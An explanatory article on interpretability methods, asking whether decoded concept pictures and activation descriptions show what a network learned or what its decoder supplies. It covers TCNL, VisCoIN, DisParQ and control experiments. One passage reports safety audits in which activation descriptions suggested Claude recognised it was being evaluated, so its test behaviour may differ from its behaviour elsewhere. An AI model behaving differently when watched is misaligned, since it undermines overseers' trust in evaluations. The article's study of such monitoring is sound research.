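# Concept supervision or a strong decoder: how to tell what a network has learned from what its decoder can draw

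## Networks, decoders and concept supervision

An artificial neural network that classifies images turns each picture into long lists of numbers, called features, and computes its answer from them. People cannot read these numbers directly, so researchers often train a second component, a decoder, to turn the features into something a person can inspect, such as a picture, a sentence or a label. If a decoder draws a good horse's head from the features of a horse photograph, the drawing is consistent with two explanations. The network may have learned what a head is, so that its features carry that information, or the decoder may have learned what horses' heads look like from its own training pictures and need little more from the network than "horse" to draw one.

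A forensic artist presents the same difficulty. A witness offers three words, "bearded, thin, fifty", and the artist draws a convincing face, with a hairline and a crease beside the mouth. The drawing alone doesn't show how much of that face the witness remembered, because a practised artist can draw a convincing face from any three words. To find out, one has to see what happens to the drawings when the witness changes.

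### From pixels to features

A network receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. AlexNet, a 2012 classifier studied in much of the older literature, takes 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. Its first layer slides 96 small filters, which are tables of weights, across the grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixel values by a filter's weights, adds the products and replaces any negative sum with zero. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right produces large numbers wherever brightness drops from left to right. The second layer does the same to the output of the first, so its filters can respond to arrangements of edges. AlexNet has five of these convolutional layers, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every number depends on all the numbers in the previous layer. Between some layers, a pooling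 step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid.

The network's representation shrinks considerably in the later layers. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) lists 9,216 numbers after the fifth convolutional layer and its pooling step, 4,096 after each of the next two layers, and 1,000 after the last, one per class.

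An image's features at a given layer are the numbers the network produces there, and the part of the network that produces them is the encoder. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, make the same division for brains and note that the boundary depends entirely on which region is being studied. If a researcher studies a region one stage later instead, the processing between the two regions counts as encoding rather than decoding.

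### What the labels supply

A network starts with random weights. For each training image, it outputs a probability for every class, and the training procedure shifts all the weights slightly to raise the probability of the correct class. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.39 if the network gave "horse" a probability of 0.25 and about 0.11 if it gave 0.9. The penalty depends only on that probability, so a network can lower it by responding to the horse's legs or to the grass that surrounds most of the horses in the training set.

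Networks can learn concepts without being trained on labels for them. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared single filters inside trained networks with human annotations of where more than a thousand visual concepts appear in a large set of images. For each filter, they marked the regions with the top 0.5 percent of its responses. They counted the filter as a detector for a concept if the overlap between those regions and the annotation exceeded 4 percent of their union, a lenient threshold. In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, while more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth, even though these networks were trained without part labels. The training task also mattered. A network that learned to add colour to colourless images developed almost no colour detectors, and Bau and colleagues conjecture that the concepts that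 emerge are those the task requires. A classifier trained only on class labels may therefore have learned "leg" or not, and we cannot tell which from its training labels.

Concept-level supervision makes the concept part of the training. It comes in several forms:

- **Attribute labels** are answers to questions about the whole image, such as whether the animal has hooves. Concept bottleneck models use them most directly: the network first predicts the attributes, then computes the class from its predictions.
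- **Part labels** mark the pixels that belong to a part. In the annotations that Bau and colleagues assembled, one pixel can carry the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. They used the annotations to test networks, but the same kind of label can train one.
- **Pictures of parts** are images of, say, the head alone. Wang and Zhu (2022), in *TCNL*, used them as training targets in the experiment that first posed the choice between concept learning and a strong decoder in this form.

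These forms of supervision differ greatly in how much they specify. Picking one class out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, and twenty yes-or-no attributes take at most twenty. A mask over a 227 by 227 image consists of 51,529 yes-or-no decisions, although neighbouring ones mostly agree. Pictures of parts specify still more, but they require a decoder from the start, because the network's features have to be turned into a picture before they can be compared with the target. Training on pictures of heads therefore teaches both the network to encode heads and the decoder to draw them.

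### Decoders, from a weighted sum to a language model

The linear probe is the smallest decoder in common use. To tell cats from dogs, it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and outputs "cat" if the sum exceeds a threshold and "dog" otherwise. Because the probe does so little computation, its success suggests that the distinction is already present in the features in a simple form. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call such information "explicit", on the condition that the probe also works on examples outside its training set. A probe that separates one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog would work even on signals from the retina, since any two different images produce different responses there. Testing the probe on new cats and dogs shows whether it can distinguish the categories.

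Other decoders map features back to pixels. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a network $f$ to take the features $\phi$ of an image $x$ and minimise the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - f(\phi)\rVert^2 .$$

The function that minimises this error is the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[x \mid \phi]$, the average of all natural images that could have produced those features, weighted by how probable each one is. Blur in the output therefore reflects details that the features leave open. If the features establish that there is a horse but not which way it faces, the average is a blurred horse with a head at both ends. From AlexNet's last layer, their decoder turned 1,000 numbers into a 128 by 128 colour image, which is 49,152 numbers. Because the average is over natural images, the output also depends on the decoder's prior, meaning what it has learned about likely outputs before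 it receives any features.

A pretrained image generator has a far stronger prior than an inversion network. It has already learned to produce realistic images from a large collection of pictures, and the features only steer it. The generator outputs one plausible image where the inversion network would output a blurry average, so blur no longer shows which details the features don't specify. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that when a decoder with a complicated prior reconstructs images from brain activity, a good-looking reconstruction no longer indicates that the brain region encodes all the detail in it.

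Language models can also serve as decoders, usually for the features (called activations in the literature) of other language models. There are two current designs. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that answer a researcher's questions about activations placed in their prompt. They learn from questions with known answers, such as questions about a system prompt that the oracle does not see (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which needs no question. One language model, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a short description. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under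 study, so the verbalizer starts with everything that model has learned about the world and about which texts are likely.

### Frozen and joint training

Training can use the error in a decoder's output to update only the decoder, or to update the network as well. In the first case the network is frozen, so anything correct in the output came from features the network already had or from the decoder's prior. In joint training, the error also updates the network, so its features can change to suit the decoder.

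Dosovitskiy and Brox ran both versions on the same architecture. With AlexNet frozen, the reconstruction error roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. When they trained AlexNet along with the decoder, the errors from the higher layers fell sharply, and the images from the fifth layer were almost perfect. They took the difference between the two versions as an estimate of how much image information AlexNet had lost because it was trained for classification. Pictures from a jointly trained pair therefore show what the features can hold when drawing is part of the goal, but are poor evidence of what classification alone had put there. Wang and Zhu's method trains the pair jointly by design, since the network learns the concept through the error in the drawn part.

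Natural language autoencoders fall in between. The model under study is frozen, so its activations don't change, while the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together to make the reconstructed activation match the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to what the activation contains.

### Two scores for pictures

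To compare a decoded picture with its target, researchers commonly use two numbers. Mean squared error (MSE) takes the difference at each pixel, squares it and averages over the picture. For a target $c$ and an output $\hat{c}$ of width $w$ and height $h$,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{w h}\sum_{n,m}\left(c_{nm}-\hat{c}_{nm}\right)^2 .$$

A mean squared error (MSE) of zero means a perfect match, and lower is better. The value depends on the pixel scale, so an MSE of 400 on the usual range from 0 to 255 becomes about 0.006 if the same pixels run from 0 to 1.

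Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern. Higher is better, and identical pictures score 1, the maximum. Its standard formula uses the means $\mu$ of the two patches, their variances $\sigma^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{xy}$:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)} .$$

The constants, about 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, prevent division by zero. Programs compute the score in small windows and average the results.

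A target patch of four pixels with the values 90, 90, 110 and 110 has a faint edge between a darker and a lighter half. Its mean and variance are both 100.

| Output | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 110, 110 (identical) | 0 | 1 |
| 110, 110, 130, 130 (20 brighter throughout) | 400 | 0.98 |
| 110, 110, 90, 90 (edge reversed) | 400 | −0.55 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 (flat grey) | 100 | 0.37 |

The brightened patch and the reversed one have the same MSE, since every pixel in both is off by 20. SSIM separates them, because reversing the edge changes the covariance from 100 to −100. Flat grey, which contains no edge, has a better MSE than the brightened copy, which preserves the edge. A decoder trained on squared error therefore does well by blurring whenever it lacks information.

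Both scores also average over the whole picture. If nine tenths of a target is blank background and the decoder gets that right, a reversed edge in the remaining tenth gives an MSE of only 40 and an SSIM of about 0.85. A picture with an SSIM above 0.9 can therefore still have serious errors in the part that matters, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing what a decoder with no useful features would have scored on the same pictures.

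### Relying on the output, and controlling for the decoder

People already judge models by what decoders produce. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in pre-release safety audits of its Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the autoencoders' descriptions indicated that Claude was aware of being evaluated, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary user conversations. If the descriptions are accurate, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

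But the verbalizer is derived from Claude and shares its knowledge of coding benchmarks. If an activation encoded only "bug report from a well-known Python project", the verbalizer could add "this is a test" from its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a verbalizer could infer more than the activation encodes and describe structure that is not there. They also pushed Claude's activations towards and away from a direction associated with being tested, and the descriptions mentioned testing more and less often to match. The verbalizer therefore does respond to something in the activations, but how much of the 26 percent comes from there is still unknown. Some descriptions also contain inventions. In one, Anthropic found a quoted phrase about a white jacket that was not in the original text.

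Reliance on reading activations is likely to grow. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs catches less. He gives this as a reason to develop monitoring that inspects activations directly.

The remedy is a control experiment, a second version of the experiment that removes one possible source of the result and keeps everything else the same. Suppose that judges who see the artist's drawing pick the right man out of a line-up of ten 60 percent of the time. That result alone doesn't show whether the likeness came from the witness or the artist, so the same artist, who knows the crime and the district, makes another drawing with a stand-in who never saw the man. If the judges still succeed 45 percent of the time, most of the likeness came from the artist. If they drop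 to 10 percent, which is chance, it came from the real witness.

With a network, the experimenter can remove the concept-level supervision, the network's training or the features. Each removal tests a different explanation, and a control rules out only the source it removes. The stand-in controls for what the artist already knew, but a real witness might have seen the man only in a newspaper photograph, not at the scene. Testing for that requires a second stand-in who has read the newspaper.

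## The original contrast: drawing concepts with and without concept supervision

Wang and Zhu ran a control of this kind in 2022. Their method, Transparent and Controllable Network Learning (TCNL), trains an image classifier together with a decoder that draws the head, torso, legs and shape of the animal in the photograph. The drawings were good, and Wang and Zhu wanted to show that this was due to what the network had learned "rather than a powerful concept mapper", which is their name for the decoder. So they also trained the same network without concept supervision of its features and compared the drawings.

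### How TCNL works

TCNL divides an ordinary convolutional classifier into early and deep layers. The early layers form a shallow extractor, which all the concepts share. The deep layers form several concept extractors, one for the head, one for the torso and so on, and each takes the shallow extractor's output. A final classifier concatenates the features from all the concept extractors and outputs a class. The concept mapper turns the features from one concept extractor into a picture of that concept, using transposed convolutions, which are layers that enlarge a grid of numbers. During training, a discriminator network learns to tell the mapper's pictures from the annotated ones.

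The training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\text{Loss} = \lambda\,\text{Loss}_{\text{gan}} + \mu\,\text{Loss}_{\text{similarity}} + \eta\,\text{Loss}_{\text{classification}}$$

Each term trains a different set of parts.

| Term | Falls when | Parts it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | the drawing matches the annotated picture pixel by pixel (MSE) | concept extractors, mapper |
| GAN (adversarial) | the discriminator mistakes drawings for annotated pictures | concept extractors, mapper, and the discriminator, which pushes the other way |
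| Classification | the correct class gets a high probability | shallow extractor, concept extractors, classifier |

The shallow extractor therefore learns from class labels alone, even in the full method. The mapper gets all its information about a particular photograph through this extractor, so training on part pictures can't add information that the shallow features lack. It can, however, change which information the concept extractors keep and how they arrange it.

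Wang and Zhu surveyed 79 people to choose the concepts. Their mammal dataset has 2,500 photographs, 500 each of cats, dogs, cows, horses and pandas, and 10,000 part pictures, four per photograph. The head, torso and leg pictures come from pixel-by-pixel annotation. The shape pictures come from the Laplacian operator, a fixed formula that traces outlines by comparing each pixel with its neighbours to find abrupt changes in brightness. A second dataset has 2,000 indoor scenes in four classes, with beds, sofas, shelves and seats as the concepts.

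### The result

Wang and Zhu used VGG-11, an older convolutional classifier, for the contrast on the mammals. The versions with and without concept supervision had the same parts, learning rate and batch size.

| | Head | Torso | Leg | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE without the concept constraint | 222.67 | 113.50 | 95.07 | 357.95 |
| MSE with it | 54.82 | 48.03 | 26.47 | 205.06 |
| Fall in MSE | 75% | 58% | 72% | 43% |
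| SSIM without the concept constraint | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| SSIM with it | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

MSE values this large only make sense on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Their square roots give the typical error, which for a head fell from about 15 brightness levels to about 7. The SSIM gains of 0.03 to 0.06 look small in comparison, partly because there was little room for improvement. The head's distance from a perfect SSIM fell from 0.10 to 0.04 and the leg's from 0.06 to 0.02, roughly in proportion to the falls in MSE. The exception is shape, whose MSE fell by 43 percent while its distance from a perfect SSIM only fell from 0.26 to 0.23. The shape drawings apparently got closer in brightness without getting much more of the line pattern right, even though lines make up most of a shape picture.

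The mapper had the same design in both versions. If it could draw a good head from any features that indicated "horse", the two versions should have scored about the same. They didn't, so the features mattered, and a strong decoder can't be the whole explanation.

But the control's drawings of heads, torsos and legs weren't bad either. They reached an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.94, although its concept extractors had learned only from class labels. VGG-11 may pick up parts without part labels, as Bau and colleagues found for AlexNet. Or the mapper may have supplied the parts from its prior, or the scores may be high because most of each picture is blank and easy to get right. Wang and Zhu don't report scores for a blank canvas or an untrained network, so we can't distinguish these explanations using their results.

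Their results for other networks are another reason not to read the scores as a measure of concept knowledge. AlexNet with full concept supervision had an MSE of 115.04 for legs and 505.09 for shape, both worse than VGG-11 without concept supervision. For the torso, the two were nearly equal (111.56 and 113.50). Yet the supervised AlexNet and the supervised VGG-11 both classified the mammals with 82 percent accuracy. An AlexNet trained on pictures of legs probably doesn't know less about legs than a VGG-11 that had no such training. More likely, the two architectures keep different amounts of pixel detail, or their mappers differ, since Wang and Zhu allow the structure of each part to vary with the network.

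### Practice at drawing

The contrast has a more serious problem. In the full method, the two drawing losses also train the concept extractors to suit the mapper, but the control's extractors don't get this training. Either this training or the supervision on concepts such as heads could explain the better drawings.

Suppose the forensic artist works with two witnesses who saw the same man equally well. One has spent a month in the artist's studio, learning which details the artist can use and in what order to give them. The drawings made from her descriptions will be better even if she remembers no more of the face.

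For a network, practice would mostly mean learning to keep detail. The exact position of the head and the shade of the coat do little to distinguish a horse from a cow, so a classifier can discard them. TCNL's drawing losses train the extractors to keep these details, as joint training did for AlexNet in Dosovitskiy and Brox's experiment.

Keeping detail also helps more here than it would with other targets, because the part pictures are made from the same photograph that the network receives. Suppose the head extractor passed on the whole photograph unchanged. The mapper trains on 2,500 head pictures, so it could learn to find the head itself and blank out the rest. The drawings would be excellent, but only the mapper would have learned what a head is.

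The shape pictures give a rough idea of how far detail alone can lower the error. Tracing an outline takes a fixed formula and little or no knowledge of animals, yet the MSE for shape fell by 43 percent. The 32-point gap between that and the head's 75 percent doesn't measure knowledge of heads, because the targets differ in how much detail they contain and how much of the frame they fill. A more direct test would be a third version in which the extractors are first trained to redraw the whole photograph and a new mapper is then trained to draw the parts.

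The shallow extractor, the head extractor and the mapper together amount to a segmentation network, which marks the pixels belonging to an object or part. If this network picks out heads in photographs it has never processed before, then something in it has learned about heads. A defender of TCNL could therefore argue that practice and knowledge are hard to separate. But Wang and Zhu's conclusion is about the extractors, and the network's success doesn't show which component finds the head. The argument also depends on success with new photographs, which is hard to judge from this experiment.

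### What the experiment leaves unreported

Wang and Zhu say they scored each image in the two datasets, and they report no split into training and test images. The supervised scores in the contrast are identical to those in their general evaluation of VGG-11, so the contrast presumably used the same images. A network can partly memorise 2,500 photographs and their part pictures. The full version has more weights available for this, because the drawing losses adjust both the extractors and the mapper. Its greater capacity to memorise may account for some of the gap in MSE.

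Wang and Zhu also describe the control only briefly. They write that it lacks the constraint "for encoding concept information", and in the caption to their sample drawings they specify that they removed it for the concept extractors. This probably means that the drawing losses still trained the mapper but not the extractors. The scores fit that reading, because a mapper with random weights would be unlikely to reach an SSIM of 0.9. It isn't clear, though, whether they cut off both drawing losses or only the similarity loss.

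It is also unclear whether the mapper was trained alongside the network or afterwards. This could matter a lot, because a mapper trained alongside the network has to keep adjusting as the features change, and in the control they change for reasons unrelated to drawing. A mapper trained afterwards, on frozen features, might draw better and narrow the gap.

Each concept and version was scored from a single run, so the gain of 0.03 in SSIM for shape might be luck, though the fourfold difference in the error for heads probably isn't. Some later studies of concept-based networks do repeat their runs. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) trained each network from three random starts and reported the mean and spread on test images. They also compared the learned concepts directly with human annotations.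 Their network and an older one reconstructed a set of bird photographs equally well, with an error of 0.05, but their network's concepts matched the annotations better, with an F1 score of 0.55 against 0.41. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections.)

Wang and Zhu do have some evidence that doesn't depend on the mapper. On the mammals, TCNL raised classification accuracy from 68 to 82 percent for VGG-11, from 76 to 82 for AlexNet and from 70 to 74 for ResNet-50. There is no obvious reason why practice at drawing would help a network tell cows from horses, so these gains favour the view that it learned something useful about the animals. On the indoor scenes, however, accuracy rose only for AlexNet and fell slightly for the other two. Wang and Zhu also compare TCNL with the original networks, which have no separate concept extractors, and don't give the accuracy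 of the control.

They also counted "concept-related neurons". For heads, they erased the head from a photograph, recorded how far each activation in the last layer of the head extractor fell, and counted the neurons whose fall was above the average. TCNL increased the share of these neurons for every mammal concept, but the measure is weak because the threshold moves with the data. If nine out of ten activations fall by 1 and the last falls by 11, the average is 2 and the share is 10 percent. If five fall by 0.2 and five don't change, the average is 0.1 and the share is 50 percent, even though the layer barely responds to the head.

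### Later networks with concept decoders

One way to address the doubt is to accept a very strong decoder and keep it fixed. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) introduced VisCoIN, which starts with a trained classifier and an image generator that learned to produce realistic pictures without class labels, and keeps both frozen. A small trainable network reads the classifier's hidden layers and computes activations for a set of concepts (256 for birds). A single linear layer predicts the class from these activations, and a "concept translator" converts them into the generator's input so that the generator redraws the photograph. Nobody labels the concepts; they form because the system has to use them to redraw the photograph and reproduce the classifier's answer.

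With a prior this strong, a convincing drawing of a bird is not evidence of what the network has learned. When Parekh and colleagues reduced the number of concepts from 512 to 64, the drawings as a group became more like real bird photographs. Their Fréchet inception distance, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, improved from 17.27 to 6.3 (lower is better). But each drawing became less like its own photograph, with MSE rising from 0.156 to 0.203. With less information about the particular bird, the generator apparently relied more on its prior.

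Parekh and colleagues therefore tested whether the drawings depend on the concepts. For 1,000 test images, they switched off the concepts that contributed most to the class prediction, had the generator redraw the image, and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell from its value for the unaltered drawing. As a control, they switched off the same number of concepts at random. For birds, at the lowest of their relevance thresholds, the median fall was 0.251 for the relevant concepts and 0.034 for random ones. The generator is the same in both conditions, so its ability can't explain the difference. This comparison is better controlled than TCNL's because only the features change between drawings and nothing is retrained.

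VisCoIN has a version of the practice problem too, though. One term in its loss requires the frozen classifier to give the drawing the same class as the original photograph. Without that term, the drawings were closer to the photographs (an MSE of 0.142 instead of 0.161), but switching off relevant concepts had almost no effect. At a relevance threshold of 0.2, the median fall was 0.001, compared with 0.146 for the standard version. So the result depends on training the concepts to produce drawings that the classifier recognises. Parekh and colleagues suggest that too much weight on this term may fill the drawings with spurious features that happen to produce the required class.

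The likeness doesn't all come from the concepts either. To improve the reconstructions, VisCoIN has a side channel that bypasses the concept layer and supplies five of the generator's fourteen input vectors. The frozen generator can also cause the opposite error, because a concept may be present in the network but never show up in a picture if the generator can't draw that feature.

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, avoid pictures altogether and limit what the decoder receives. Their network sits on top of DINOv2, a frozen vision network that learned without labels, and their decoder rebuilds DINOv2's 768-number summary of an image instead of its pixels. All it gets about the image is a coded description. This lists 16 part concepts out of a possible 1,024, assigns one of them to each cell of a 32 by 32 grid, and gives each concept 16 appearance codes with 64 possible values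 apiece. The total is easy to count:

$$16\times 10 \;+\; 1024\times 4 \;+\; 16\times 16\times 6 \;=\; 5792 \text{ bits}$$

The decoder can receive no other information about the image. A simple classifier trained on the rebuilt summaries still reached 83.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 image classes, compared with 83.4 percent for DINOv2's original summaries.

The training also restricts the practice that TCNL allows. Pardyl and colleagues block the error signal from the appearance codes before it reaches the concepts, so the concepts can't shift to make the appearance codes' task easier. In a second stage of training, they freeze the vectors that define the concepts. Some practice remains, because the decoder's error still shapes the concepts by another route during the first stage. Most of their evidence that the concepts correspond to parts doesn't involve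 the decoder. They compared the concept maps with human part annotations that weren't used in training. They also showed 120 participants examples of a concept and asked which of four regions in a new image it matched. Participants chose correctly 69 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Limiting the description does not limit what the decoder can learn. As Pardyl and colleagues point out, short codes can be paired with a large dictionary on the decoder's side. The tables that translate DisParQ's appearance codes contain about 50 million trained parameters. The description is also more than 500 times as long as it needs to be to identify one of 1,000 classes, so it can easily encode the class along with the parts. A decoder that can infer the class can then fill in a good deal from its prior.

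## What a decoder can produce without the network's knowledge

Before designing a control, an experimenter has to write down what a good drawing would be evidence for and what else could have produced it. In an experiment like TCNL, "the network has learned what a head is" includes at least five claims, and any one of them can be false even if the drawings are good.

| Claim | Meaning for the concept "head" | How it can be false despite good drawings |
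|---|---|---|
| Present | The features carry information about the head in this photograph | The decoder drew the head from its prior |
| Readable | A simple decoder can extract that information | Only a large decoder can extract it |
| Learned | Training put the information there | Features from random weights give equally good drawings |
| General | All this also holds for new photographs | The network memorised its training images |
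| Used | The network's own answer depends on the information | Removing it doesn't change the classification |

A raw photograph contains all the available information about the horse's head, yet the camera that took it has learned nothing about heads. A classifier's features may record exactly where the head is while its answer depends only on the coat. Generality can also fail on its own. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained a network without labels, using a method that gives altered copies of the same photograph similar features. They cropped the copies but left out the usual colour changes. A linear probe on the resulting features classified 95 percent of the training images correctly but only about 20 percent of new ones.

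### Four other sources of a good drawing

The decoder can use its prior to produce a realistic head without any information from the features, but that head will match a particular photograph only by chance.

A decoder can match the target much better if it can guess the class. Wang and Zhu's mammals come in five equally common classes, so naming the class takes $\log_2 5 = 2.3$ bits. Suppose that, at one pixel of the head pictures, the average brightness is 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160 for the five classes, with a variance of 400 within each class. A decoder that always outputs the overall average, 120, has an MSE of 1,200. If it receives only the class and outputs the class average, its MSE is 400. The error falls by two thirds, although the features have supplied nothing about this animal's head except its class, such as panda. A classifier's features nearly always indicate the class, so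 this could explain a better match in almost every experiment of this kind.

The features may also just preserve the input while the decoder does the recognising, which was the doubt about TCNL's head extractor. This possibility matters for a common way of comparing vision networks, which is to train a separate decoder for each and see how well it reconstructs the original images. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) does this and finds that networks with higher-resolution input give better reconstructions. The comparison is a reasonable way to measure how much detail the features keep, but it doesn't show whether a network has learned any concept.

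Finally, someone may have picked the best of many outputs. If a decoder given no useful features produces a convincing likeness 2 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will be convincing is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33 percent. The attempts can differ in image, random seed, decoder settings or scoring method.

### Information in the features and information a decoder can use

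Information theory limits what the features can contain. If $X$ is the photograph, $Y$ the concept and $f$ the network, the data processing inequality states that

$$I(f(X);Y) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The features can't hold more about the head than the photograph does. For the same reason, the drawing can't hold more about this particular head than the features do, as long as the decoder has no other source. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, point out that sharpening a picture after the data have been recorded therefore adds no information about the target. The limit fails only if information enters by another route, for example if test images were among the decoder's training images.

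But the inequality makes training look useless, since no network can improve on the raw pixels. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain the difficulty with encryption. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, yet an ordinary reader can predict almost nothing from it. They therefore define information relative to a family of decoders $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. For features $Z$,

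$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z).$$

Each term on the right is the lowest average logarithmic penalty, the same penalty used to train classifiers, that any decoder in the family can reach. The decoder receives an empty input in the first term and the features in the second.

Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 at random, and the horse faces left exactly when they differ. Together they determine the direction, so they contain one full bit about it. A linear probe can't use that bit. By this measure, its best prediction is always a probability of one half for each direction, so the usable information is zero. If the network's next layer outputs 1 whenever the two features differ, the same probe can use the whole bit. The layer has made the information easier to use without adding any in the ordinary sense. *Data Checklist* (2024)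 uses this distinction to reconcile useful features with the data processing inequality. Information is "present" if any decoder at all can extract it, and "readable" if a decoder from a tightly restricted family can. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that features can hold a lot of information about a concept and still score low if they encode it in a highly nonlinear form.

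The empty-input term measures the prior. A decoder that predicts most heads well without any features has a low penalty from the start, and the difference between that penalty and the penalty with features measures only what the features add. For pictures scored by squared error, this difference is the MSE of the best fixed picture minus the MSE of the drawings. In the pixel example, the best fixed picture had an MSE of 1,200.

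A conditional version of the measure accounts for the class guess by using a decoder that already has the class as the baseline. It counts only what the features add to that baseline. In the pixel example, the features would have to bring the error below 400.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a limited sample, and the bound grows with the complexity of the decoder family. A very flexible decoder can fit accidents of the sample, so a high score on its own training images may reflect what the decoder has memorized rather than information in the features.

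### When the decoder ignores its input

A decoder can become so good at predicting images that it stops using its input altogether. The clearest examples are variational autoencoders. In these, an encoder turns an image into a short code with some randomness in it, and a decoder tries to recover the image from the code. The usual training minimises the sum of two terms. The distortion $D$ is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to the original image. The rate $R$ measures how far the code for one image departs from a typical code. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, show that the two terms bracket the information $I$ that the code carries about the image:

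$$H - D \le I \le R,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the images, a constant. With ideal components, $D = H - R$. Every unit of information in the code lowers the distortion by one unit and raises the rate by one unit, so the sum is always $H$. Training then has no reason to prefer a code that describes the image to an empty one.

Alemi and colleagues trained the same architecture on handwritten digits with different weights $\beta$ on the rate. Its powerful decoder predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. They measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

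| $\beta$ | Rate | Distortion | Sum | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input; an 8 came back as a 3 |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Right digit and stroke width, other details vary |
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly pixel-perfect |

The first two versions have almost the same sum, and both generate good-looking digits. Only comparing each output with its input, or looking at the rate separately, shows that one of them discards the image. The version that copies best has by far the worst sum, and it generates poor digits from random codes.

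In a smaller experiment, Alemi and colleagues generated data from a hidden two-valued variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with each observation. With ordinary training, the model reproduced the distribution of the data but put only 0.0002 nats in the code. When they trained the same model to reach a rate of 0.5 nats, it reached 0.4999 and recovered the hidden variable almost perfectly. Dozens of random starts gave essentially the same results.

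These encoders could learn to leave their codes empty because putting more information in them raised the loss. With a frozen network, using the features doesn't add to the decoder's loss, so the decoder is less likely to ignore them completely. It may still leave much of their information unused if its prior already predicts most of the picture. TCNL's similarity loss also penalizes a drawing for differing from its own photograph, whereas any realistic head can satisfy an adversarial loss that measures only realism.

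### Generator priors in feature visualization

Researchers met the same problem when they tried to picture what a single neuron responds to. In feature visualization, they start with random noise and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Without further constraints, the result is mostly noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't look like anything recognizable. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) arranges the remedies from weak to strong. Weak ones penalise fine detail or require the image to keep activating the neuron when shifted slightly. The strongest use a learned model of real images.

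Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used such a model. They took a generator $G$ that already turned the features of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, into realistic images. They then searched for the generator input $y$ that most activated a chosen neuron $\Phi_h$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\,\big(\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y\rVert\big).$$

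The second term, with $\lambda = 0.005$, keeps the input small. Both networks stay fixed, so the search can only find images that the generator can draw. The results looked almost real, but Nguyen and colleagues had chosen the settings that gave the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated the neuron and how recognisable it was, so a clear picture was not evidence that the search had found what the neuron responds to most.

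Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the realism came from the neuron or the prior. They trained three new networks on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 with ordinary photographs and 1,000 with altered ones. One network's altered photographs had their quarters shuffled, another's had their colour channels swapped, and the third's were blurred. The generator stayed the same. Neurons for ordinary classes gave coherent, naturally coloured, sharp images, and neurons for altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. The prior evidently didn't impose normal layout, colour and sharpness on every neuron. But they conclude only that these properties don't come exclusively from the prior, and the test covers broad properties of the image rather than parts such as heads. The generator also drew the faces of people and animals badly for hidden neurons, even where an older method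 with a simpler prior did better.

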